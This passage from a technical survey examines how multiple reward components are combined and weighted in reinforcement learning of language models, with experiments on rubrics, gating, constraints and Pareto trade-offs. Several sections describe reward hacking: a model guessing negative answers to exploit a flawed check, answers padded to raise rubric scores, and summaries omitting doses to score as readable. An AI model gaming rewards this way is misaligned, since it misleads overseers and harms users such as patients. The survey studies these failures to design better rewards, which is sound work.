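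With the flawed check, the minimum can give a reward only on the roughly 5% of problems whose true answer is negative. The 1.7B model still learned something and reached 0.387. The 4B model fell to 0.051 and gave negative answers 76% of the time. A minus sign was always right on the problems that could earn a reward, and the other problems gave no reward that could have discouraged it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the all-or-nothing rule within parts of a rubric. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, such as the phases of a medical consultation, and the reward is

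R = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

where W is the total weight of the criteria in a group and g is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

The rubric for the blood-pressure trial gives 4 points for the finding, 3 for the patients and 3 for the dose. "The drug lowers blood pressure" earned 0.4 under the sum but earns nothing if the three criteria form one group. Grouping also makes the average reward depend most on the criterion the model misses most often. Suppose the model states the finding 95% of the time, the patients 90% and the dose 20%, independently of one another. Stating the dose 10 percentage points more often adds 0.03 to the average reward under the sum and 0.086 under the grouped rule. The same increase for the patients adds 0.03 under the sum and 0.019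 under the grouped rule.

The study trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical questions. *Coverage* is the score on rubrics like those used in training, and *appropriateness* is the score on physicians' criteria that training never used:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
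| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same, with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on what their rubrics left out. Here, grouping the same criteria, with their original wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding the criteria up was part of the cause. Changing the weights recovered none of it. Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as strict conjunction, and in all of these versions no criterion earns points on its own.

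Every trained version still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The groups' scores are added together, so extra material still raised the reward, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Putting all the criteria into one group would prevent this, but in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups every answer then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The single-group version had lower coverage, at 33.5, and its appropriateness was no better, at 36.9. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, and only the rewritten version helped much. Language models did all the judging.

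The study also tested its rewards before training by editing the untrained model's answers. When the rewards were summed, merely naming a relevant item raised the score by 7.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. A developer could run this check on any reward with few resources.

### Making high scores worth less

Compensation is also weaker when each further gain on a component counts for less. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does this by transforming each reward model's score before adding:

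u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the response is good. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If the judgments are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good in every respect.

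Suppose one summary scores 4 above the reference on readability and 2 below it on preference, and another scores 1 above on both. Both plain sums are 2. The transformed totals are −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 for the first and −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 for the second, so the balanced summary ranks clearly higher. No increase in readability could raise the first summary's total above −2.13.

The protection weakens when a reward is well below the reference, because u is then close to r − r_ref and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. It disappears for two yes-or-no rewards on the same scale. Li and colleagues' version turned each 0 into −2.13 and each 1 into −0.13, so satisfying neither, one or both rewards gave totals of −4.25, −2.25 and −0.25. These totals are evenly spaced, like 0, 1 and 2, so GRPO's advantages were the same as with the plain sum, and the models collapsed in the same way.

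### Holding each component at a limit

The rules so far score one response at a time. A constraint instead applies to a component's average over many responses. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, constrained each component at its *proxy point*, the level beyond which raising it further makes the text worse. Training keeps the policy close to the original model while bringing each component's average v to its limit θ:

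maximise −KL + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + … + μₙ(vₙ − θₙ)

Each multiplier μ acts as a weight that rises while its component is below the limit and falls while the component is above it. In the version that performed best, a multiplier could become negative, which pushes its component back down after it exceeds the limit.

They tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, writing replies in everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched. A mix of other automatic measures stood in for human ratings. Constrained training scored higher than fixed weights on this mix and held up better when the run was three times as long. But the limits had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low capped the final quality, and setting them 10% too high let the rewards rise past the point where they were useful. Limits found by training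 on each reward separately also worked worse than limits that allowed for the correlation between the rewards. Finding the limits requires repeated measurements of the real target, and the developer of the summariser doesn't have these.

Li and colleagues tried a constrained reward in 2026, with poor results. The reward was correctness + ν × auxiliary. After each batch, they added 0.05 × (0.5 − the share of responses earning the auxiliary reward) to ν, without letting it fall below zero. From its starting value of 0.5, ν drops by 0.025 per batch if every response earns the auxiliary reward, so it reaches zero after 20 batches. Training then continues on correctness alone. The Qwen3 models finished with a pass@4 of 0.140 and 0.222 in the brevity setting, and 0.035 and 0.040 with the flawed check. However small ν gets, until it reaches zero, dividing by the standard deviation still gives short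 wrong answers their full advantage in groups where every answer is wrong. After that, if almost all of a model's answers are guesses, there are few real solutions left to reinforce. The Llama models did better in the brevity setting, keeping their accuracy above 60%.

These runs are not a fair test of proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues set an upper limit on each component, while these runs set only a lower limit on the auxiliary one. With the flawed check, that limit required at least half of all answers to be negative. Only 5% of the correct answers are negative, so an accurate model could not have met it.

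### Sending each component's credit to the right words

A high score on one component can also offset a low score on another within a single response, because GRPO gives every token the same advantage. Suppose a database query earns +1 for its format, +1 for running without errors and −1.5 for returning the wrong result. Every token gets +0.5, including the wrong column name that caused the failure.

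Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, direct each component's advantage to the tokens it concerns. They feed the response back to the model with the information that all the checkers use, such as an error message or a reference query, and then again with one checker's information removed. A token is relevant to that checker if the model's predictions at that point change. The component's advantage at each token is multiplied by

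(1 − β) + β × relevance / average relevance in the response

If β = 0.5 and the column name has four times the average relevance for the result but a fifth of the average for the other two checks, its advantage becomes −1.5 × 2.5 + 2 × 0.6 = −2.55, so the update now discourages the error. Compared with GDPO, the method raised average accuracy for two model sizes by 1.3 and 1.6 points on database queries, and by 1.2 and 0.7 points on following instructions. The multipliers average 1 over a response, so the update still encourages a bad response overall if its total is high.

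An omission is harder to locate because the missing dose has no token in the summary. The method might still penalize the full stop after "blood pressure", where a model given the missing condition would have kept writing.

### A gate for the summariser

Neither of the summariser's two components, readability and predicted approval, is a suitable anchor. Leaving out the dose can raise both scores, so a gate on either would let through summaries it should block. Choosing the anchor by drift wouldn't help, because both components have shortcuts.

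The developer therefore needs a third component, such as factual accuracy. The table returns to summaries A to D from the discussion of proxies, with invented accuracy scores. The gated reward pays the average of readability and preference when accuracy is at least 0.8, and the trust-anchored reward uses accuracy as the anchor with both λs set to 1:

| Summary | Target | Readability | Preference | Accuracy | Equal-weight sum | Minimum | Gated | Trust-anchored |
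|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |

The sum puts A barely ahead of C, and the minimum gives them the same score. The gate separates them, but only because of where the threshold is. With a threshold of 0.6, C would pass and win with 0.78. Trust-anchored gating needs no threshold, and no summary's reward can exceed its accuracy score. However, the proof behind it covers only yes-or-no rewards.

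Both rules depend on the accuracy check being right. D would earn 0.86 whenever the check wrongly let it through the gate. If A passes the check 90% of the time, D earns more than A on average once D passes more than 68% of the time. A common kind of check, which tests whether each statement in a summary agrees with the paper, could easily pass D more often than that, because "The drug lowered blood pressure" does agree with the paper. The check has to look for what is missing, for example by asking a second model to name the patients and the dose from the summary alone.

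A strict check also removes some training signal. On the densest papers every summary may fail it, which makes the gated reward zero for the whole group. Although the model is then not pushed towards easy but misleading text, it also learns nothing from those papers about writing an accurate summary.

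## What reasons are given for the weights

A developer who uses a gate must still choose numbers, such as a threshold, a λ, or the ratio between readability and preference for summaries that pass. Papers often explain that choice in one sentence, and some give no explanation. The usual justifications are that there was no reason to use unequal weights, that one component matters more than another, or that the chosen setting performed best in a trial. A few researchers instead derive the weights from data, and an old result in statistics seems to favor equal weights in general.

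### Equal weights by default

*DeepSeek-R1* gives no reason for weighting the accuracy and format rewards equally, though it does explain other parts of the reward. For example, DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs.

A search for a published run that gives equal weight to a readability score and a rater-style preference score found none. The closest match is the last training stage of the same DeepSeek model, where the reward for an everyday request was

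reward-model score + format reward + language-consistency reward

DeepSeek-AI kept the language-consistency reward because people found the output more readable. Every term has a coefficient of 1, without a stated reason. Little can be inferred from these equal coefficients about each term's influence, because the language reward is a proportion between 0 and 1 while a reward model's scores have no natural scale. Longer training on the preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so as its main precaution the company used them only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, without lowering their weight.

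The unstated argument for equal weights is presumably that a developer with no reason to prefer one component should treat them all alike. But the effect of equal weights depends on how the developer has divided quality into components. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), for example, evaluates lay summaries of biomedical papers with 11 equally weighted automatic metrics. Four measure relevance, four readability and three factual consistency, so readability makes up 36% of the overall score and factual consistency 27%. Adding a fifth readability metric would change these shares to 42% and 25%, even though nobody would have decided that factual consistency should matter less. The paper uses the metrics for evaluation, not training, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward.

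Some developers instead justify their weights by ranking the rewards in order of importance. *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model that extracts the numerical results of clinical trials in a fixed format. It justifies its weights on the grounds that they put factual accuracy ahead of format. This priority is sensible and rules out equal weights, but it doesn't determine whether the ratio should be 2:1 or 20:1.

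### Trying several settings

A developer can also train with several sets of weights and keep the best. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) recommend equal weights based on such a trial in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models to turn a written description of a business process into a flowchart in a standard notation. Automatic metrics score each chart on three qualities: syntax (whether it obeys the rules of the notation), simplicity (whether it is easy to follow) and match (how closely it agrees with a reference chart). Each quality's score is an average between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the chart is invalid. The training algorithm is related to GRPO and computes advantages in the same way.

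The researchers compared equal weights with three schemes that put 60% on one quality and 20% on each of the others. These are the results for models that they had first fine-tuned on example charts:

| Model and emphasis | Syntax | Simplicity | Match | Valid charts, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama 8B, syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
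| Llama 8B, simplicity | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama 8B, match | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen 14B, equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 14B, syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen 14B, simplicity | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen 14B, match | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, equal weights did best, and raising the weight on a quality lowered its score every time. The Qwen results don't support the abstract's claim that equal weighting consistently outperforms the alternatives. Emphasising syntax made no significant difference to syntax or match and slightly improved simplicity. Emphasising simplicity improved both simplicity and match but considerably lowered the syntax score. Simplicity went up under all three schemes, whichever quality had the extra weight, probably because a model can make any chart simpler without understanding the process.

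The ranking of the weightings also changed with the starting point. When Rombach and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, Llama trained with equal weights scored 0.664 for syntax, practically the same collapse that they blame on the 60% weight in the other run. In that setting, emphasising match beat equal weights on all three qualities, with 0.867 for syntax.

One comparison in the paper, which the researchers included to check their code, casts doubt on most of the others. They trained with equal weights using two separately written programs that compute the same reward. The fine-tuned Llama finished with a syntax score of 0.926 in one run and 0.869 in the other. Without fine-tuning, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839. Runs with identical weights can thus differ by 0.06 or even 0.17, as much as many of the gaps between different weights. The paper's significance tests can't correct for this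 because they compare the charts of two finished models across the test descriptions. A small p-value is evidence that those two models differ, but not that the weights, rather than chance in training, caused the difference. The drop to 0.662 is larger than either gap, but Llama also fell that far under equal weights.

The paper's 48 configurations come from 24 training runs, one per setting, because each trained model is counted both with and without a grammar restricting its output. All the scores in the table come from the metrics that the models trained on, and nobody checked whether people found the charts easier to follow. The averages also leave out invalid charts, which makes the Llama model with only 38 valid charts look better than it should.

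Equal weight could have been given to each quality or to each metric. Syntax combines 16 metrics, simplicity 15 and match 7, so weighting all 38 metrics equally would have put 42% of the weight on syntax, 39% on simplicity and only 18% on match.

Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *CAREAgent*, reached the opposite conclusion about equal weights. Their model reads a patient's record and writes clinical orders, such as a drug with its dose and frequency. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with GRPO on about 3,500 difficult cases. Format, reasoning and answer each earned +1 or −1, with a language model judging the last two. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's orders that were right with the share of the reference orders that it found:

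| Weights (format : reasoning : answer) | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |

With equal weights, the model did about as well as with no reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues explain that the model had already learned the format and basic reasoning from fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning should focus on complex reasoning and correct answers. They suspect that a heavy weight on reasoning produced arguments that sounded coherent but led to worse orders.

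The first part of this explanation agrees with the influence formula. If every response has the right format, the format component adds the same number to every total, so it doesn't affect how the responses compare. The three settings then weight reasoning against answers at 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2. At 1:1, a wrong answer with sound reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with flawed reasoning, while at 1:2 the right answer gets more.

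These figures are averages over three runs, so they are more trustworthy than single runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed. The lead is large on ClinicalBench, at 4 points, and between 0.8 and 2.2 points on the other two tests. A language model computed the F1 scores by comparing the orders with reference orders, much as the answer reward did, so the test probably favored the setting with the most weight on answers. Hou and colleagues didn't try the answer reward alone, so the table can't show whether rewarding the reasoning helped.

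In a third trial, the weights hardly mattered. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plan reports on unusual medical cases, using six reward components between 0 and 1. The four for evidence and clinical content have a weight of 0.20 each, and the two for valid tool calls and for structure and image placement have 0.10 each. The stated reason is that format scores reach their maximum early and shouldn't outweigh content. But a score that has reached its maximum no longer varies and can't outweigh anything, whatever its weight, so the lower weights make a difference only before that point.

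Chu and colleagues repeated the training with three other sets of weights and averaged four test measures. Their own weights scored 71.68, equal weights 70.93, a set favoring literature retrieval 70.95, and a set favoring image placement and overall quality 70.65. Tripling the weight on image placement raised the image placement score only from 74.12 to 74.63. They report one result per set and no spread between runs. Their own weights beat the mean of the other three sets by about 0.8 points. If all four sets were equally good and runs with the same weights had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the top set would have about the same lead on average.

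In this task, removing a component had a larger effect than changing the weights. Without the reward for finding the article that originally described the patient, the average fell to 69.83, and the score for recognising what was new about a case fell by 3.3 points.

The three trials gave different results for equal weights, but they don't contradict one another, since each used its own components, models and starting point. They are a reason to try several weights on a new task rather than copy someone else's. The weight sweep by Liu and colleagues on answer length, in which halving a weight changed little, supports the same conclusion.

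### Fitting weights to human judgments

A developer can calculate weights from examples of good and bad responses instead of guessing and testing them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). A language model checked each response for simple features, such as an apology or a judgmental tone. The researchers weighted these features so that their total, combined with an ordinary reward model's score, would rank ideal responses above flawed ones in a small set of comparisons. In the same year, Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately. A small network trained on preference data sets the weights for each prompt, so they are not fixed.

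For the summariser, the developer could collect pairs of summaries, have people choose the better one, and find the weights that make this formula predict their choices best:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × readability difference + w₂ × preference difference))

The fitted weights depend on who is choosing and on what basis. If the people choosing are like the raters whose choices trained the preference score, and that score already predicts their choices well, readability adds no information and the fitted w₁ will be close to zero. That weight would correctly reflect what raters prefer, but it would all but remove the readability component, which the developer added for patients who read less well than the raters. A useful fit would need other data, such as which of two summaries led patients to answer more questions correctly.

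Fitted weights also reflect only the responses in the data. If all the pairs come from the untrained summariser, few of the summaries gain readability by omitting the dose, so the fitted weights won't necessarily penalise that omission. Baldo and colleagues encountered the same limit when a policy learned new habits that exploited their retrained reward model.

### Giving unreliable scores less weight

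A weight can also reflect how far the developer trusts a score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, do this without any fitting. They had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules and noticed that some rules agreed with human preferences much less often than others. The less accurate rules tended to have higher *entropy*, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the scale:

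H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of responses with a particular rating. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The method therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2), so that a rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

On a public safety test, the weighted total picked the better of two responses in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights and 86.0% for a weighting network like ArmoRM's. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the test's five parts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, the weighted total scored 83.1%, and equal weights scored lower than random ones (77.7% compared with 80.6%).

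Entropy is a doubtful measure of reliability, though. A flawless score that spread responses evenly from worst to best would have the highest entropy and get the lowest weight. *ENCORE* includes a theorem that a rule with maximum entropy should get almost no weight, but its proof assumes, rather than shows, that such a rule doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones. The observed correlation may hold only for language-model ratings on safety rules like these.

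The weights may also not work as intended in GRPO, since the researchers tested only how the total ranks existing responses and trained no policy on it. If 5% of responses break one yes-or-no rule and half break another, the first rule has lower entropy, so it is treated as more trustworthy and gets 1.28 times the weight of the second. But its standard deviation is only 0.22, compared with 0.50, so if the rules are uncorrelated, it has little more than half the influence of the second.

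A developer who has human judgments for comparison can measure each score's reliability directly. Suppose each score and the quality it stands for both have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. A response that scores one point above average is then, on average, only ρ points above average in quality. If the developer values two qualities equally, and each score carries information only about its own quality, the weights should be in the ratio ρ₁ : ρ₂.

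In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight readability metrics with human judgments and found that most, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade, correlated poorly. The best language-model judge they tested had a correlation of 0.56. The reward models built for GRPO in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predict how people would rate feedback on a story. Their correlation with human ratings of overall constructiveness was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a group of language-model judges.

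With correlations of 0.56 for readability and 0.43 for preference, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43, which is nearly equal. If readability is instead measured by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, for which Belem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 on research summaries, the weights become 0.26 and 0.74. The right weights therefore depend more on which readability score is used than on the difference between a good readability judge and a typical preference score. These correlations come from different tasks and, as noted earlier, would probably be lower within a GRPO group. Lowering a score's weight reduces the effect of its random errors, but training also pushes the policy toward outputs that the score wrongly rates highly.

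### The statistical case for equal weights

The best-known defence of equal weights comes from research on prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes looked at tasks such as predicting students' performance from their test scores and earlier grades. Putting the measures on a common scale and adding them often worked nearly as well as using weights fitted to data, and better than expert judgment. The statistician Howard Wainer had argued mathematically in 1976 that replacing the best weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Equal weights also avoid the risk of fitting chance patterns in a particular sample.

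A small calculation shows why the loss is often small. Take two scores with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the right weights are 3 and 1. The table gives the correlation between the equally weighted total and the rightly weighted one:

| Correlation between the two scores | Agreement of equal weights with the right total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 |

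When two scores tend to agree, equal weights reproduce the right total very well, even if one weight should be three times the other. They do much worse when the scores conflict or when one score should count negatively. If the right weights were 3 and −1 and the scores were uncorrelated, the equal-weight total would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the right total.

The argument therefore depends on four conditions. The scores must have the same spread, which sum-then-normalise doesn't ensure. A higher score must never be worse, anywhere in its range, when the other scores are held fixed. The scores shouldn't conflict strongly, and the chosen measures must cover what matters. In the case-report trial, dropping a component did more harm than any change of weights, which fits the last condition.

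Part of the result carries over to training. Under the simplified update used earlier, the average of any quantity rises in proportion to its correlation with the advantage. If that correlation is 0.89, a step with equal weights achieves 89% of the improvement that the right weights would. For a summariser at the start of training, the choice between a weight of 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore matter little, provided that its two scores vary for ordinary reasons and don't conflict, and that the developer has first equalised their spreads.

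Equal weights can become unsuitable as training proceeds, because the statistical result applies to people or things that don't respond to the formula. A university that predicts students' grades from an equally weighted sum doesn't change the students by doing so. GRPO, however, changes the policy after every batch to raise the sum, which can undo the conditions that made equal weights safe. For example, the two scores may begin to conflict. When further readability starts to reduce understanding, as it did with summary D, the right weight for readability is negative, and the fixed positive weight pushes the policy the wrong way. The statistical result supports equal weights as a starting point when the scores agree, but it doesn't show how long they stay adequate.

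In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) studied indices that combine many indicators, such as country rankings. They measured an indicator's importance as the share of the variation in the overall index that it explains. For linear relationships, this share is the square of what influence measures in a GRPO group. Importance often differed from the published weights because indicators vary by different amounts and correlate with one another. The researchers proposed deciding how important each indicator should be, then searching for weights that produce that result. An index designer can do this once for a fixed table of countries, but for a model in training, the weights would need to change as the responses change.

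### A weight as an exchange rate

These arguments don't settle how much a developer should care about each component, which is a value judgment. The weights express that judgment as a rate of exchange between components. If the reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, one more unit of r₁ raises it as much as w₁/w₂ more units of r₂.

The rate is easiest to judge when both components have meaningful units. Suppose the summariser's readability score falls evenly from 1 at grade 6 to 0 at grade 16, so that one grade level is worth 0.1. Let the other component be the share of questions about the paper that a second model can answer correctly from the summary. With equal weights, lowering the reading level by one grade raises the total reward unless the share of correct answers falls by 10 percentage points or more. Few developers of medical summaries would agree to that trade if it were stated explicitly. A developer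 willing to give up at most one point per grade would need weights of about 0.09 for readability and 0.91 for correct answers, a ratio of 1:10.

The range of the scale affects the rate as much as the weight does. If the same score ran from grade 6 to grade 26, one grade would be worth 0.05, and with equal weights a one-grade improvement would offset a loss of 5 points instead of 10. Whoever wrote the scoring function would have halved the effect of each grade on the reward, perhaps without noticing.

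In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on health questions, GRPO made the Qwen model's answers 3.3 grades easier to read but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, or about 1.5 points per grade. Llama lost about 0.5 points per grade, or 1.6 with the jargon-weighted version of the method, and BioMistral's answers became easier without losing accuracy. The losses were most common on questions about facts and on requests for suggestions, where a missing detail probably matters most to a patient. Qiu and colleagues present the readability gains as substantial and acknowledge the loss of accuracy, but they don't say how large a loss per grade would have been too much, so readers can't judge whether the training succeeded.

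A preference score seems to have no units, but the Bradley-Terry formula supplies some. A lead of 0.20 in the reward model's raw score corresponds to 55% of raters preferring the response, since ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. A developer could therefore decide that one grade level is worth as much as moving raters from an even split to 55–45. The reward is then

R = raw preference score − 0.2 × grade

An outsider can understand this rule and object to it, which is hardly possible with weights given only as "0.5 and 0.5". The rule works only with the raw score, because compressing the score to a range from 0 to 1 changes how much a given lead counts. The components must also be summed before they are normalised, because normalising each one first would set a new exchange rate between them in every group.

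A single rate is still too simple. Lowering a summary from grade 16 to grade 12 may make it readable to many more people than lowering it from grade 6 to grade 4. A readability score that gives less credit for each further grade would reflect this better than any fixed weight on a linear score. It also matters whose rate is used, because a patient deciding about a drug, a doctor and a hospital's press office would probably accept different losses of detail. A developer could ask them to choose between pairs of summaries that differ in both readability and detail.

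DeepSeek-AI's reason for using the language-consistency reward comes close to being a reason of this kind. The company trained with and without the reward and judged the tradeoff between performance and readability from the results. The comparison supports including the reward, but not choosing a coefficient of 1 over 0.5.

### What an adequate justification would report

To justify its weights convincingly, a paper would need to state the rate of exchange between components in units an outsider can judge, and explain why that rate is acceptable. It would also need to report each component's standard deviation within groups and the correlations between components, both early and late in training. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how strongly each component influenced the model. In the flowchart trial, Rombach and colleagues suspect that a 60% weight made the reward depend almost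 entirely on one quality. If the components had equal spreads and were uncorrelated, the one with that weight would account for 82% of the variance in the advantage. But Rombach and colleagues report no spreads within groups, so their explanation remains a guess.

The case would also need trials with neighbouring weights and with the component left out, each repeated enough times to separate the effect of the weights from chance. The two runs with identical rewards scored 0.926 and 0.869, which suggests a standard deviation between runs of about 0.04, though an estimate from a single pair is crude. If it is right, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two weightings, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about ten runs of each. The flowchart study had one run of each weighting, except for equal weights, which had two.

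Finally, someone has to measure the outcome with something other than the rewarded scores, on prompts that were not used to choose the weights. None of the three trials compared its weightings by how people judged or used the results. For the summariser, the natural measure is whether readers can answer questions about the research. If readers answer 70% of questions correctly under one weighting and 75% under another, detecting the difference with the same 80% chance takes about 1,250 answers per weighting. That means 125 readers answering ten questions each, or somewhat more because answers from the same reader tend to be similar. Guo and colleagues recruited 150 readers for their comparison of summaries, so a test of this size is feasible for two or three weightings, but not for dozens.

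## Whether fixed weights can reach the wanted trade-off

A developer may have good reasons for choosing certain weights and still not get the intended balance. Some researchers argue that no set of fixed weights can reach certain trade-offs, and that the weights should therefore change during training.

### A trade-off that no weight selects

Suppose the summariser could follow one of three policies. The first writes very plain summaries, the second writes full but dense ones, and the third strikes a balance. The table gives invented average scores and the total reward at three weights on readability:

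| Policy | Readability | Preference | Total, weight 0.25 | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Full | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available policy scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The scores of all such policies make up the *Pareto front*. All three policies here are on the front, but no weight gives the balanced policy the highest total. With a weight of w on readability, the plain policy's total is 0.3 + 0.6w and the full policy's is 0.9 − 0.6w. At least one of these totals is always 0.60 or more, and the balanced policy's total is never above 0.55.

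On a graph with one score on each axis, outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the total moves that line outward until it touches the last available outcome. That outcome is always the plain or the full policy, never the balanced one, because the balanced policy lies below the straight line joining the other two.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its case against fixed weights on this geometry. It considers the problem especially serious for language models because a network's average scores are a non-convex function of its parameters.

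### Why randomising removes the dent

The three-policy example leaves out mixtures of policies. A model that writes a plain summary half the time and a full one the other half averages 0.60 on each score. This beats the balanced policy on both scores, so the balanced policy is no longer on the front once mixtures are allowed.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give a similar example with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Choosing between the first two at random with equal probability earns an average of 1.5 on each reward, so the third is never needed. They conclude that fixed weights miss part of the front only if the policy has to be deterministic. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) repeats the result. Lu, Wang and colleagues cite both works for the objection,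 but both also include this reply.

When a model writes one response per prompt, its average score on a component is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its score. Mixing two policies therefore gives average scores on the straight line between theirs. Every point on the line between two achievable outcomes is thus also achievable, which makes the set of achievable outcomes *convex*.

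Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for tasks with many steps and finitely many states and actions, where the policy may randomise at each step and need not commit to one behavior at the start. Every Pareto-optimal outcome therefore maximises some weighted sum, though some weights may be zero. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough for K objectives, so the summariser would need at most two.

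These proofs assume the model can represent any policy. A real network can represent only some policies, so the set of scores it can achieve could still be non-convex. But a complicated relation between parameters and scores doesn't by itself make the set non-convex.

### What remains of the objection

A weight can give the wanted outcome the highest total and still leave it tied with others. At a readability weight of 0.5, the plain policy, the full policy and every mixture of them have a total of 0.60. A developer who wants the even mixture has found the right weight, but the reward doesn't steer training towards that mixture over the other tied policies.

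Adjusting the weight does not get the developer closer either. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the only optimum from the full policy to the plain one, so average readability jumps from 0.30 to 0.90. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost every choice of weights selects a deterministic policy at a corner of the front.

Their remedy is to reward randomness by adding α times the entropy of the policy's choices. The best policy then picks each behavior with probability proportional to e^(total/α). With α = 0.1 and the three behaviors in the table, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises average readability only from 0.57 to 0.60. A KL penalty against a reference model smooths the result in the same way. Both methods lower the total. When Lu, Herman and Yu tested several values of α on a simulated hopping robot, the largest, 0.8, made training steadier but lowered final performance.

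Mixing may also be unsuitable. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and a similar problem arises for a patient who reads a single summary, because every summary under the even mixture scores 0.30 on one of the two scores. The convexity result concerns averages, so it doesn't help a developer who wants each summary to be balanced.

Changing the weights during training doesn't solve this. In a group with one summary of each kind, the average is about 0.58 on both scores, so the balanced summary is below average on both and gets a negative advantage at any positive weights. The developer needs a different rule for combining the scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of 1 on both scores and equal weights,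 the largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 for the plain and full summaries and 0.225 for the balanced one. But the developer has to apply the rule to each response separately. Applied to average scores, it again favours the even mixture of plain and full summaries, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.20.

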